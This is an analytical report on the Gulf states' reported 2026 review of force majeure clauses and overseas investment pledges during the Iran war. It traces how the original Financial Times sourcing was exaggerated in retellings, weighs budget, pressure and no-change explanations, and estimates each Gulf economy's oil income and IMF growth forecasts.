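# The Gulf states' review of force majeure clauses and US investment commitments during the 2026 Iran war

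## What the Financial Times reported in March 2026

On 5 March 2026, in the first week of the US-Israeli war on Iran, the Financial Times reported that several Gulf governments were checking whether force majeure clauses could release them from contracts. Its source said they were also reviewing their investment commitments. The story spread quickly because Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar had promised to invest very large sums in the United States when President Donald Trump toured the region in May 2025. Much of the later coverage treated the review as a plan to take those promises back, although the source had described something broader and much more tentative.

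Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Kuwait are the four big economies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), which also includes Bahrain and Oman. Oil and gas still pay for most of what their governments do. Over decades the four have put part of that income into sovereign wealth funds, state-owned funds that hold shares, property and whole companies at home and abroad. The largest include Saudi Arabia's PIF, Qatar's QIA, Kuwait's KIA, and Abu Dhabi's ADIA and Mubadala. Mills, Uppal and Maccioni, writing for Reuters on 11 March, put the total held by the region's sovereign funds at $5 trillion. A Gulf government that loses revenue can sell foreign assets or stop buying new ones, and either choice affects companies and sports leagues far from the Gulf.

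Force majeure, French for "superior force", is a contract term or legal rule that excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing. On 2 March Iranian drones struck plants belonging to QatarEnergy, the state energy company, at Ras Laffan and Mesaieed. The company stopped making liquefied natural gas (LNG) and declared force majeure to the buyers it could no longer supply (IBTimes UK, 2026). A day after the strikes it also announced a halt to urea, polymers, methanol and aluminium production, according to *Gulf conflict challenges affecting businesses in the energy sector* (2026), a client note from the law firm Reed Smith. A government that has agreed to invest abroad is in a different position, because it owes money rather than gas, and the war had cut its income without making payment physically impossible.

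### The war, February to December 2026

The war began on 28 February with American and Israeli air strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In response, Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, US bases and the Gulf states, where they hit airports, hotels and energy plants. It also attacked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz and declared the strait closed on 4 March. About a fifth of the world's oil and gas passes through the strait, which lies between Iran and Oman. The Financial Times published its report the next day, 5 March, when nobody could know whether the closure would last weeks or most of the year.

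Pakistan mediated a two-week ceasefire that began on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad failed that weekend, and on 13 April the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports while Iran kept its own restrictions on the strait. Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely on 21 April. In mid-June, the US and Iran agreed an interim deal to end the war and reopen Hormuz. *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026) reported that this framework left the Iranian nuclear programme to later talks. The two presidents signed the deal on 17 June. Gulf sources and diplomats were already saying that three months of fighting had badly shaken their confidence in American protection, according to *Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (Nakhoul, 2026).

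The deal held for about three weeks. MEED's *Iran and US break peace deal and resume Gulf attacks* (2026) reported that US forces struck Iranian military targets on 7 July, after attacks on three tankers in the strait, and that Iran hit American sites in Bahrain and Kuwait on 8 July. Washington restored its blockade within a week. The fighting eased in August, but the two sides did not reach a final settlement within the 60 days set by the June agreement. MacCammon's *The Iran peace deal expires* (2026) described a standoff over Hormuz with no remaining framework to contain it. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two large diplomatic efforts since February, each of which had produced only a temporary pause. The two sides began exchanging strikes again around the start of September.

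Trump said in October that the US would not resume its strikes before the midterm elections of 3 November, but US forces carried out small strikes on Qeshm Island, in the Strait of Hormuz, the day before the vote. On 12 November, while a Qatari plan for a phased reopening of the strait was circulating, Trump wrote that the US did not need a deal. Croucher (2026), in *Trump says no Iran deal*, thought that position might change before the end of the month. Later in November, Iran fired drones at US installations in Bahrain and Kuwait. At the start of December the war was in its tenth month, with no settlement. On 3 December, US Central Command said its blockade had turned back 163 vessels, and Iran claimed that another tanker had struck a mine in the strait, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. The head of Iran's armed forces also threatened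 energy plants across the region if anyone attacked Iran's own again, according to Stephen N R (2026), in *Trump says US ‘kicking the hell out of Iran’*.

### One official and several claims

The fullest reprint of the Financial Times report is Dawn's *Gulf countries reviewing US investments amid Iran war* (2026), published in Pakistan on 7 March. Dawn dates the original to Friday, but Reuters and The Express Tribune's *Financial strain from ME war force Gulf countries to rethink investments* (2026) date it to Thursday, 5 March; the Friday date may come from the print edition. Everything in the report about the content of the review comes from one person, whom the newspaper called a Gulf official. On the day of publication, Reuters' *Gulf states could review investments due to financial strains* said that the agency could not immediately verify the story and that the Financial Times had not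 given the official's name or position. The report's other unnamed source, an adviser to a Gulf government, said only that the prospect of a review had caught the White House's attention.

The official said that three of the four big Gulf economies had jointly discussed the strain on their budgets and economies, but declined to say which three. The official also said that "a number of Gulf countries" had started to check internally "whether force majeure clauses can be invoked in current contracts" and were reviewing investments they had promised or planned. The war might affect sports sponsorship, contracts with businesses and investors, pledges to foreign governments and companies, and decisions about selling state assets. The official called the review precautionary and attributed it to lower energy income, losses in tourism and aviation, and higher defence spending.

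"Three of the four" refers to the governments that talked to each other about money, and "a number of" refers to those that had started reviews. The wording does not establish that these are the same group. The second group could be two governments or five, and might include Bahrain or Oman. Some or all of the three were presumably among the reviewers, but the official did not say so in the words that Dawn printed.

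The legal check is also separate from the investment review. Force majeure is a defence against a claim under a contract, so lawyers could usefully look for a clause in agreements with construction firms and fund managers, and in sponsorship deals, which are normally contracts too. It would not be relevant to much of what the official listed. A government doesn't need it to sell shares it owns. It also doesn't need it to go slow on a public pledge, unless somebody has turned the pledge into signed agreements.

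The Financial Times opened by saying that budget pressure "could" lead Gulf states to reassess their overseas investments, and its post on X, which The Express Tribune reproduced, used the same word. But the official spoke of reviews that had already begun. Probably both were true, because officials could have been reading contracts and adding up commitments before any government had decided to change anything. Someone who saw only the post would have concluded that the reviews had not started.

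A smaller ambiguity is which statement the official meant to qualify with "especially if the war and related expenses continue at the same pace". In Dawn, the condition follows the sentence about the reviews. In the Reuters version, it applies to the possible effects on pledges, sponsorships and holdings. The Reuters placement makes more sense, since a review that has already started hardly depends on how long the war lasts, but the reprints are not enough to confirm it. The official's exact words also differ between reprints. Dawn quotes "the budget strains", while a reprint of Reuters by the Pakistani broadcaster Dunya News quotes "budgetary pressures".

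The official's quoted remarks do not mention the United States. The Financial Times brings it up in background paragraphs, which describe the 2025 pledges and say that any move affecting investments in the US or other Western states might push Trump towards diplomacy. The newspaper attributes this point to no one, so it seems to be the reporters' own inference. The inference is reasonable, but many readers took pressing Trump towards diplomacy to be the purpose of the review.

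### How the story changed in the retelling

Within days, other outlets had treated the discussion among three governments and the review by "a number of" countries as the same thing. The Siasat Daily's *Gulf states weigh pulling investments from US, as war impacts budget* reported that three of the four major economies had "quietly begun reviewing" whether they could invoke force majeure, though it quoted the official correctly a few paragraphs later. The headline also named the United States as the place investments might be pulled from, which the official had not done.

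Other outlets wrongly reported that all four countries were involved, not three. The original sentence lists all four immediately after "three of the four", so omitting "three of" makes the claim apply to them all. Al-Khabar Al-Yemeni's account of the *Financial Times* report said all four economies were jointly discussing the pressure. *Gulf states signal investment review as Iran conflict strains budgets*, published by Turkey's Harici, described all four as "collectively assessing" it. IBTimes UK went furthest, writing that Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Kuwait had begun an internal review of their financial agreements with Washington. The same article then gives the correct version, including the official's refusal to name the states, and cautions that an internal review is not a withdrawal.

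Larger outlets also narrowed the report to American investments. DW, the German public broadcaster, wrote that the Financial Times had quoted a source on three Gulf states reviewing proposed investments in the US. Even Dawn, whose text is the most complete, put "US investments" in the headline of an article about overseas investments in general. The New Arab was more careful, noting that the Financial Times had not named the three economies and that it was unclear "if or which investments could be affected".

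These errors all exaggerate the story by adding states, making their intentions sound firmer or making the United States the target. The official had said that some unnamed Gulf governments were reviewing their contracts, but a reader who relied on the headlines would have thought that the four richest Gulf monarchies were preparing to leave their US contracts.

### CNN, Reuters and the question of sources

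CNN then published its own story, which the Kosovan news site Telegrafi relayed in *Trouble for Trump*. A Gulf official told CNN that "a number" of the region's governments had started reviewing internally whether force majeure clauses in their foreign contracts could give them some relief. The reasons were lower energy revenue from slower production and disrupted exports, a decline in tourism and aviation, and rising defence spending. CNN said it could not confirm which countries were involved, and credited the Financial Times with the original report.

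CNN's report is weak corroboration. Its sentence about force majeure is nearly identical to the one in the Financial Times and lists the causes in the same order. Two officials from different governments would be unlikely to describe the same policy in the same phrases. One official may have spoken to both newsrooms, or someone may have handed out a prepared statement. CNN also took the "three of the four" claim from the Financial Times rather than its own source, so it did not independently confirm that claim.

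On 11 March, Reuters also cited a single unnamed Gulf official, who said that three of the big four GCC economies were assessing current and future investments and sponsorships "if this lasts long". The official said that a review of sovereign wealth fund strategies had already started and that reversing pledges or selling assets was among the possibilities. This account is close to the careless retellings of a few days earlier, which had combined separate claims, because Reuters does attribute the review to three of the four economies. However, the Reuters story does not mention force majeure, so it does not support what those retellings said about it.

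Their official also said that high-level representatives of the governments had held talks, but that the funds had not and the assessments were "not coordinated". This is consistent with the joint discussion reported in the Financial Times if ministers or their deputies discussed the damage together and each government then reviewed its own finances. It is evidence against the idea that the Gulf states were preparing to withdraw as a bloc. The Circuit's *Gulf states review sovereign wealth funds amid Iran conflict* changed "three" to "at least three" and said the states were "formally" conducting reviews, which the Reuters text does not support.

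The official who spoke to Reuters said the reassessment covered global holdings, not only American ones. Mills and colleagues gave examples of what could be affected: up to $50 billion that the UAE had agreed to invest in Canada, a $30 billion coastal development in Egypt by the QIA-backed company Qatari Diar, Qatar Airways' sponsorship of Formula 1 through 2027, Mubadala's tennis tournaments, and PIF's partnership with the 2026 World Cup. Nobody said that any of these was under threat. The official did not suggest that decisions were close, and said governments would look at the balance sheet once the war was over and then work out how to cover the losses.

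The source may be the same person again, since the unnamed three of four, the sponsorships and the condition about a long war all recur. But the detail about talks between governments is new, and the phrasing differs much more than CNN's does, so a second source is quite possible. Reporters in three newsrooms judged that someone with access was telling them the truth, which is some evidence for the claims. Still, all the reporting comes from between one and three people, and the force majeure claim may well come from only one.

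None of the three newsrooms named the states. A Telegrafi headline listed Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar, but those are the three countries that made pledges to Trump in 2025, and the three the official meant could just as well include Kuwait. The UAE's foreign ministry told Mills and colleagues that its investment plans had not changed, which does not show whether its lawyers had been reviewing contracts. None of the stories identified a contract or clause, so an American company with Gulf investors could not have learned from them whether its own agreement was under review.

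## Three explanations of the review

The Gulf official who described the review to reporters said the reason was money. Others soon offered different accounts, most of which fit one of three explanations. The budget explanation is that lost revenue and war costs would force Gulf states to cut their overseas commitments. The pressure explanation is that someone disclosed the review mainly to influence Washington. The no-change explanation, which the UAE government put forward, is that the review was a precaution and left long-term investment plans unchanged.

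### The budget explanation

In *Disappearing Gulf Capital*, a May essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Rebecca Patterson drew on reasons much like the official's to argue about where the money would go. Energy sales have long supplied between half and nearly 90 percent of Gulf government revenue, so earlier falls in the oil price quickly put big projects at risk. The 2008 slump contributed to a debt crisis in Dubai. In 2026 the war cut energy income again. It also cut tourism, which Gulf governments had built up partly to protect themselves from such shocks.

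Meanwhile the governments needed more money at home. Patterson cites a mid-April estimate by the research company Rystad Energy that repairs to the region's energy plants would cost more than $25 billion, not counting other construction. She also expects more defence spending. She argues that it would be reasonable for Saudi Arabia and its neighbours to bring capital home to replace lost revenue, at least in the near term.

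Mallaby and Patterson argued in *Is the Gulf Still the Capital of Capital?*, a podcast recorded in April, that the Gulf exporters were under financial strain because they could not ship enough oil, although the war had raised its price. Earlier Gulf busts, they said, came from cheap oil. Patterson was struck by a report that the UAE had asked the US Treasury about a currency swap line, an arrangement for obtaining dollars in an emergency. She took the request as a sign of how fragile even a very rich state's budget can become.

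Her conclusion is more modest than her title. She says that Gulf capital "will not dry up", because these economies normally run large surpluses and have to invest them somewhere, but she fears a smaller flow in 2026. As early signs of retreat, she mentions Saudi Arabia's withdrawal of a $200 million gift to New York's Metropolitan Opera and its decision to stop funding the LIV golf league after the 2026 season. She concedes that a third change, a cut in the share of PIF's money that goes abroad, looks more like long-term strategy than a reaction to the war.

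A much stronger version came from an unnamed industry source in Drop Site News' *Gulf Funds Are Recalibrating American Investments*. The source thought divestment was inevitable ("Just mathematically, it will have to happen") and that the funds would do it without announcing a change of policy. DW's *No more big spenders* (2026) quotes Majed al-Ansari, the spokesman for Qatar's foreign ministry, as saying on 17 March that "there will be an effect", because Qatar would be busy rebuilding, strengthening its defences and dealing with the regional crisis.

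Higher defence spending does not necessarily take money away from the United States. Tim Callen, an economist at the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) in Washington, told DW that more Saudi arms purchases would be consistent with the kingdom's promise to spend and invest more in the country. Patterson accepts that American arms makers might benefit, but expects the amounts to be small compared with what the sovereign funds put into other American assets.

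### The pressure explanation

The Financial Times had already hinted that the review was meant to push Trump towards diplomacy, and on 6 March the markets site investingLive went further. Its commentator called the report "undoubtedly aimed at putting pressure on the US", either to subsidise the Gulf's defence or to seek peace with Iran. The 2025 pledges were one of Trump's signature achievements, so a story that put them in doubt was "likely floated to get his attention". On this view, the threat of a reassessment is enough to send a signal without anyone having to sell anything.

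The commentator had no source for this and inferred a motive from who stood to gain. The same post suggests that the leaks could have come at Iran's urging, which is hard to reconcile with "undoubtedly".

Reuters' *Gulf states can make a financial point to Trump*, a Breakingviews column, made a more careful case just after the Reuters report of 11 March. Gulf rulers had warm relations with Trump and were unlikely to criticise him in public, but they had reason to be angry. Qatar had given him a Boeing 747, and entities linked to a senior Abu Dhabi royal had bought a stake in World Liberty Financial, his family's stablecoin business. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had together committed $24 billion to the bid for Warner Bros Discovery by Paramount Skydance, which the Trump-aligned Ellison family backs. Trump then struck Iran against the advice of some of these governments.

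The column then discussed what the Gulf states could withhold. Leaving the Paramount deal, or PIF's purchase of the games company Electronic Arts, would be a pointed snub, but it is extremely hard to get out of a nearly completed acquisition. Abu Dhabi's MGX could drop its stakes in OpenAI and the Stargate data-centre venture, but that might hurt the UAE more than the United States, since Abu Dhabi wants to be an AI hub and depends on Nvidia's chips. The governments had more room to cut back their 2025 pledges, which run for about a decade and mostly had no specific contracts behind them when they were made. The column described a $4 billion Saudi sports tie-up and support for American LNG as less important strategically, and noted that Riyadh could also buy more weapons in Europe. Trump could therefore easily ignore the signals that were easiest to send.

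In the first week of the war, the Dubai billionaire Khalaf al-Habtoor publicly criticised Trump in a post on X addressed to him, asking "Who gave you the authority to drag our region into a war" and whether Trump had calculated the collateral damage. He also asked whether the decision was Trump's alone or the result of pressure from Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Middle East Eye's *Funding peace or war?* called the post the highest-profile public censure of Trump from the Gulf since the war began. Al-Habtoor holds no government office, but he is close to ruling circles in the UAE, which tightly controls what prominent people say in public. He had no record of criticising Trump before the post.

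Al-Habtoor also wrote in the post that Gulf states had contributed billions to Trump's peace initiatives and had a right to ask whether they were "funding peace initiatives or funding a war that exposes us to danger". He named one initiative, the Board of Peace, Trump's body for governing and rebuilding Gaza. He was not threatening the 2025 investment pledges, though a reader in Washington could easily have connected his remarks to them.

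Nobody has established that the UAE's rulers approved the post, although New Lines Magazine's *Emirati Billionaire Questions Iran War as Dubai Influencers Shape Public Narrative* reports that people wondered whether they had. Al-Habtoor later wrote a long reply to Senator Lindsey Graham, who had suggested that the GCC could get more involved in the fighting. The reply disappeared from X. New Lines Magazine's *Those Who Wrap Themselves in America Are Naked* suggests that such categorical statements might be hard to stand behind if the war dragged on.

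Al-Ansari came closest to giving an open warning on behalf of a government, at the same event on 17 March. He said households in almost every economy would feel it if the region "implodes" and decides to concentrate on defence and "start pulling investments". He was describing a disaster rather than announcing a policy, and he addressed the whole world, but a Qatari official had now named the withdrawal of investments as a possible consequence of the war.

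It is less clear what the Gulf states would have been pressing for. According to Cook's *Gulf Leaders Didn't Want the Iran War*, by late March their leaders were privately frustrated with Washington but had not pressed Trump to stop, and had advised his administration against ending operations too early. Madhani, Magdy and colleagues (2026), in *America's Arab allies privately urge America to finish the job in Iran*, reported that Saudi Arabia and the UAE were leading the calls to continue. Both accounts come from several weeks after the leak, and Gulf governments had pressed Trump to hold off before the war, so opinions may have changed in March. If they had not, it is hard to sustain the explanation that the Gulf states were pressing for a quick peace. They could still have been seeking American help with the cost of defence, the other aim that investingLive suggested.

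### The no-change explanation

The UAE's foreign ministry denied to Mills and colleagues that the country's plans had changed, on the grounds that its economic strategies helped it absorb geopolitical shocks. An unnamed Saudi source said that PIF was central to the kingdom's economic transformation and that the war was not expected to change the fund's long-term plans. Qatar's finance ministry did not respond, and Reuters could not get a comment from Kuwait.

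The Emirati line then became firmer. On 17 March Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, wrote to the US-UAE Business Council that the country's $1.4 trillion framework for investment in the United States would "stay on track with plans to accelerate deployment and funding" (*Letter from Ambassador Al Otaiba to the Business Community*, 2026). Eight days later, he called the commitment "firm" in a Wall Street Journal article, *The UAE Stands Up to Iran* (2026). He also wrote that a simple ceasefire would not be enough, so he was both reassuring American investors and asking Washington for a decisive result against Iran.

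PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, told a conference in Miami on 26 March that the fund "remains committed to its investments around the world" and measures returns in decades, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi PIF Commits to Global Investments Despite Iran War* (2026). This promise is less specific than the ambassador's because it gives no figure and does not single out the United States. The fund could also stay committed to its existing investments while making fewer new ones.

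Outside analysts who doubted there would be a sell-off made that distinction. Jahangir Aka, who runs an advisory firm in London, told Mills and colleagues that governments would not start by selling global assets, which still earned them income while the Gulf was under attack. He expected them to slow new commitments and defer sending money abroad until they understood the damage. Arab Center Washington DC's *Protection or Vulnerability?*, published in April, also predicted slower deal-making. Over two decades, the funds had moved into property, infrastructure and private companies, which they could not sell quickly without large losses, and Gulf governments could still borrow at attractive rates.

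Callen told DW in March that he did not expect the war to have a big effect on overseas investment strategies "at this stage", though that could change if the war went on. His later article, *The Trump Presidency, Iran War, and U.S.-Gulf Economic Relationship*, uses figures up to May and calls the setback to trade and investment "likely temporary". The Gulf wants American technology and weapons, and the United States wants Gulf capital, so both sides have reason to resume trade and investment. But he adds that reconstruction and a period of lower oil revenue could keep more capital in the region, and he thinks the Gulf may no longer be the easy source of money it seemed a year earlier.

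Semafor's *War or peace, Gulf wealth funds keep investing* rejected the idea that the funds would trim investments to show anger at Washington. It argued that Gulf investors could not move tens of billions of dollars to rivals of OpenAI and Anthropic outside the United States because no such rivals exist. That argument overlooks the option of keeping the money at home, which a government could choose out of anger as easily as for lack of money.

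### Where the explanations are compatible

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from treating three decisions as one. A government decides to review its contracts, an official decides to tell a newspaper, and the government later decides whether to change its investments. Each decision can have a different reason. A finance ministry might order a review because revenue has collapsed, and an official might then leak it so that the White House would notice. If the war ended soon enough, the ministry could close the review without cancelling anything.

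The Reuters column combines two of the explanations. It says the main reason for the review was to offset losses, but governments could also use it to register irritation. Drop Site News likewise attributes the funds' rethinking to both commercial necessity and politics. Its industry source described how a fund could delay while still saying it was committed, so public reassurance is weak evidence against private pressure. The states may also have had different motives, since the UAE's government issued most of the reassurances and the official who spoke to the Financial Times may have come from another state.

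The budget and no-change explanations overlap too. Patterson expects less Gulf money to flow, and Aka expects new commitments to slow, which could look identical in one quarter's figures. The two explanations differ over how long the slowdown would last and whether governments would later cut existing commitments.

### What each explanation predicts

The strong versions of the explanations do conflict, and five questions help to separate them.

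| Question | Budget explanation | Pressure explanation | No-change explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How severe was the strain? | Too severe for reserves and borrowing to cover comfortably | Bad enough to make the threat believable | Manageable with reserves and borrowing |
| Did the law offer an exit? | Governments would use one if they found it, and otherwise renegotiate or delay | It matters little, provided that the other side is worried | Nobody would try to use one |
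| How much was binding? | Cuts would fall first on pledges without contracts | Governments would hold back unsigned money that Trump cared about | Signed deals would close, and long-dated pledges would absorb any delay |
| Did money move? | Less new investment in most foreign countries, with some repatriation | Less for the United States in particular, or no movement if the threat was enough | Deals would continue, with at most a temporary slowdown |
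| Did Washington change course? | Not necessarily, though Gulf states might ask it for financial help | It would move towards diplomacy or offer more protection | Not because of the review |

Some outcomes would be consistent with all three explanations. If a signed acquisition closes on time, the buyer may simply have had no legal way out. The Gulf states may have tried to change American policy even if it stays the same, and a change could have many causes other than Gulf money.

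Comparing investment destinations is more useful. A government short of cash has little reason to cut investment in the United States but not in Canada or Egypt, whereas one that wants to influence Trump has good reason to. The budget explanation also implies that the states with the greatest losses should cut most. DW noted in March that Saudi Arabia could still export oil by another route but Kuwait and Qatar could not, so those two should have had more need to bring money home. The comparison is imperfect because Saudi Arabia was already struggling with budget deficits before the war.

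Timing could also help distinguish the explanations. The US accepted a ceasefire in April while shipping through Hormuz remained restricted. Governments that had held back money to push Trump towards diplomacy could have started to release it then, but those that had held it back because they lacked income would have had to wait for exports to recover.

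## How badly the war hurt each Gulf economy

Kuwait and Qatar suffered much more than Saudi Arabia and the UAE, mainly because, unlike those two, they have no ports outside the Strait of Hormuz. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected Kuwait's economy to shrink by 16.7 percent that year and Qatar's by 15.6 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for the UAE and 3.3 percent for Saudi Arabia, according to Prokerala's *IMF sees Gulf economies shrink in 2026 as Hormuz closure bites* (2026). These forecasts are for economic output. The income and savings that governments use to invest abroad do not necessarily fall at the same rate.

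### How the war reduced state income

Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil passed through the strait each day. By the end of March, traffic had dropped from around 100 ships a day to barely a dozen, according to *The war in Iran* (2026), a paper from the Polish Institute of International Affairs. An exporter that cannot load tankers fills its storage tanks and then has to shut down wells. Iraq, a non-GCC country that also exports through the Gulf, had already lost 80 percent of its production by then, and Kuwait and Saudi Arabia were struggling to store crude they could not sell.

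Gulf oil income stopped later than tanker traffic because buyers usually pay for crude several weeks after loading. When the Financial Times published its report on 5 March, Gulf treasuries were probably still receiving payments for February cargoes. The official who blamed lower energy income must therefore have been referring largely to future losses, which fits the official's description of the review as precautionary.

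Iranian strikes added losses that would outlast the closure of the strait. PISM estimated that they had cut Qatar's LNG export capacity by 17 percent and that repairs at Ras Laffan could take three to five years. Qatar could sell very little gas while the strait was shut, and would still be missing that capacity when ships could move freely again.

Iran hit the UAE's oil terminal at Fujairah, as The Badil's *Glass Decades* notes. The terminal is at the end of a pipeline that bypasses the Strait of Hormuz, so this route was vulnerable too. Saudi Arabia's alternative, a pipeline to Yanbu on the Red Sea, has a similar weakness because tankers sailing from Yanbu to Asia normally pass through the Bab al-Mandab Strait, within range of Yemen's Iran-aligned Houthi movement. By October the Houthis were firing missiles at Saudi Arabia itself. Jihad Azour, the IMF's director for the Middle East and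 Central Asia, said that month that the economic effect was limited, according to Gulf Times' *Middle East, North Africa and Pakistan GDP to contract 1.3% in 2026* (2026).

Tourism and aviation suffered almost immediately. Gulf states closed their airspace, at first completely and then in part, and Iranian strikes hit apartment complexes and ports, according to the Stimson Center. Repeated alerts kept residents at home and discouraged shopping, particularly for luxuries. These losses probably mattered most to the UAE, because Dubai depends far more on travel, trade and finance than on oil. They may be why the IMF expected the UAE's economy to shrink slightly more than Saudi Arabia's, even though both countries have pipelines that bypass the strait.

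Saudi Arabia's non-oil economy held up better. *沙特2027年预算出炉* (刘, 2026), a Chinese summary of the November Saudi budget statement, reported that non-oil activity grew by 1.8 percent up to the third quarter, while oil activity shrank by 14.6 percent. But in early September, *Iran War Threatens the Economies of Trump's Gulf Allies* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that renewed fighting was hampering longer-term Saudi, Qatari and Emirati efforts to earn more outside oil.

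Governments also had new bills, including their share of the repair costs that Rystad Energy had estimated in April. The increase in defence spending is harder to measure. Saudi Arabia plans to spend 263 billion riyals ($70 billion) on its military in 2027, about 9 billion riyals (3.5 percent) more than it expects to spend in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). That increase is small beside the planned deficit of 190.56 billion riyals, but the 2026 figure may already include wartime purchases, so the increase could understate the war's cost.

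### Oil income in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait

A closed strait makes oil more expensive, so a country with another export route can earn as much as before from fewer barrels. The IMF said in its October outlook that oil prices had almost doubled in the early months of the war, then settled at 20 to 40 percent above their pre-war level. At those prices, an exporter can sell about 17 to 29 percent fewer barrels before its oil income falls below what it was before the war.

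The table applies those prices to Saudi exports and Kuwaiti output, with each country's pre-war daily income set at 100. The Saudi volumes are Bloomberg tanker-tracking data, which the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah published in *بلومبرغ* (2026). The Kuwaiti figures come from Rahman's *Kuwait to lift oil output to two million bpd within a week* (2026) for May, Arab Times' *Straits of Hormuz closure brings Kuwait oil exports to a standstill* (2026) for August, and gCaptain's *Kuwait Oil Output at 75% of Prewar as Hormuz Transits Rise* (2026) for October.

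| Country and month (2026) | Oil per day | Price against pre-war level | Daily income (pre-war = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, January | 6.89 million barrels exported | Pre-war | 100 |
| Saudi Arabia, September | 6.22 million barrels exported | 20–40% higher | 108–126 |
| Saudi Arabia, October | About 7 million barrels exported | 20–40% higher | 122–142 |
| Kuwait, May | 573,000 barrels produced | At most double | Below 57 |
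| Kuwait, early August | Exports at a standstill | Any | Close to 0 |
| Kuwait, early October | Output at about 75% of pre-war level | 20–40% higher | 90–105 |

If a barrel sold for $70 before the war (an illustrative figure), Saudi crude exports were worth about $480 million a day in January and would have brought in between $590 million and $690 million a day in October.

Higher oil prices could not make up for Kuwait's lost output in May. It produced 573,000 barrels a day that month, which would have earned about $80 million a day at $140 a barrel if Kuwait could have exported all of them. Its actual income was much lower, because its own refineries needed some of the oil and most of the rest could not get through the strait. In June Kuwait planned to raise output to two million barrels a day, which was still below its pre-war level but would have earned $140 million a day at half that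 price. In early August it was exporting almost nothing, so higher prices could not help. Its oil minister said the country was discussing a new export pipeline with Saudi Arabia and other Arab states, but a pipeline would take years to build.

The Saudi advantage was smaller in the summer than the autumn figures suggest. Saudi Arabia reported to OPEC that it produced 10.56 million barrels a day in October, up more than 4.3 million from August, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *إنتاج نفط السعودية يقفز لأعلى مستوى منذ الحرب مع استمرار زخم الصادرات* (2026). August output must therefore have been no more than about 6.2 million barrels a day. To match its pre-war income, the kingdom needed to export between 4.9 and 5.7 million barrels a day, depending on the price. Its refineries and power stations use a good deal of its crude, so August exports probably fell short of that range.

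The pipeline explains only part of the recovery. In October, 3.93 million barrels a day of Saudi crude went through Hormuz and 3.07 million left from Yanbu. More than half of the kingdom's exports were using a strait that was supposed to be closed, as more tankers took the risk of sailing through it. The increased traffic also helped Kuwait, which, unlike Saudi Arabia, had no outlet in the worst months.

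Estimates of Saudi exports also vary. Al-Shorouk's *صادرات السعودية النفطية ترتفع إلى 5.379 مليون برميل يوميا في سبتمبر* (2026) gave 5.379 million barrels a day for September, well below Bloomberg's 6.22 million. Hilotin's *Saudi oil keeps flowing despite attacks, say trackers* (2026) discusses why such exports are hard to count. On the lower count, and with the same January figure, Saudi income would have been between 94 and 109 percent of its pre-war level. Depending on the count, Saudi Arabia gained slightly or roughly broke even in September, and in either case did far better than Kuwait had in August.

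Brent crude, the main international benchmark, passed $108 a barrel in the second week of September for the first time since May (Crooks, *High oil prices raise prospect of accelerated EV sales*, 2026). By 30 November, oil was heading for its first monthly fall in five months as Middle Eastern exports increased (Arab News, *Oil heads for first monthly loss in five on Middle East exports*, 2026). If the strait reopens fully, Kuwait and Qatar will gain more from extra sales than they lose from lower prices. Saudi Arabia could earn less, because it already exports about as much as it did before the war.

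### How the forecasts worsened

In the spring, most forecasters expected a slowdown. The consultancy Oxford Economics cut expected GCC growth for 2026 from 4.4 to 2.6 percent in its first scenario after the war began. In April the IMF lowered its forecast from 4.3 to 2 percent, Gulf Times reported. The ceasefire had just begun, and the IMF's *April 2026 Regional Economic Outlook Update* (2026) called it an important step toward de-escalation but warned that much depended on whether it held.

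The ceasefire did not last, and by October the IMF had cut its 2026 growth forecast for the GCC economies by 6.8 percentage points, to a contraction of 4.8 percent (Nagraj, 2026, *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026*). The IMF said it downgraded the wider region because the strait had stayed closed longer than it assumed in April.

| Economy | 2026 growth, April forecast | 2026 growth, October forecast | 2027 growth, October forecast | Output in 2027 (2025 = 100) |
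|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 3.1% | −3.3% | 7.9% | 104.3 |
| UAE | Positive | −3.9% | 7.7% | 103.5 |
| Qatar | −8.6% | −15.6% | 18.8% | 100.3 |
| Kuwait | Negative | −16.7% | 17.1% | 97.5 |

In April, the IMF forecast growth of 3.1 percent for Saudi Arabia (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Saudi Arabia Leads Gulf Growth at 3.1%*, 2026). Its April forecast for Qatar was 14.7 points below the pre-war one, which implies that it had previously expected growth of about 6 percent (Enterprise, 2026). An update between April and October cut the Saudi forecast for a second time, to 1.1 percent (Salaam Gateway, *MENA economies to shrink 0.5% this year, before sharp uptick in 2027*, 2026).

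The 2027 rebounds look less impressive in the last column, which combines the two years' forecasts. Kuwait would grow 17.1 percent, but from a much smaller base, so it would still produce less than it did in 2025. Qatar would only return to its 2025 level. Even that seems optimistic given the long repairs ahead at Ras Laffan, although the new LNG plants Qatar was building may make up some of the difference.

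The rebound also depends on peace. The IMF assumed that the conflict would ease in early 2027. According to EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026), the forecast has the strait starting to reopen in March and nearly back to normal by October. There was no settlement at the start of December, so a Gulf finance ministry would have been unwise to commit money abroad based on that timetable.

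In late November, Saudi Arabia estimated that its economy would contract by 2.1 percent in 2026, slightly less than the IMF had forecast. The rise in oil output during September and October may explain some of the gap, since the IMF would not have had all of those figures when it prepared its outlook.

### A shortage of cash and a shortage of wealth

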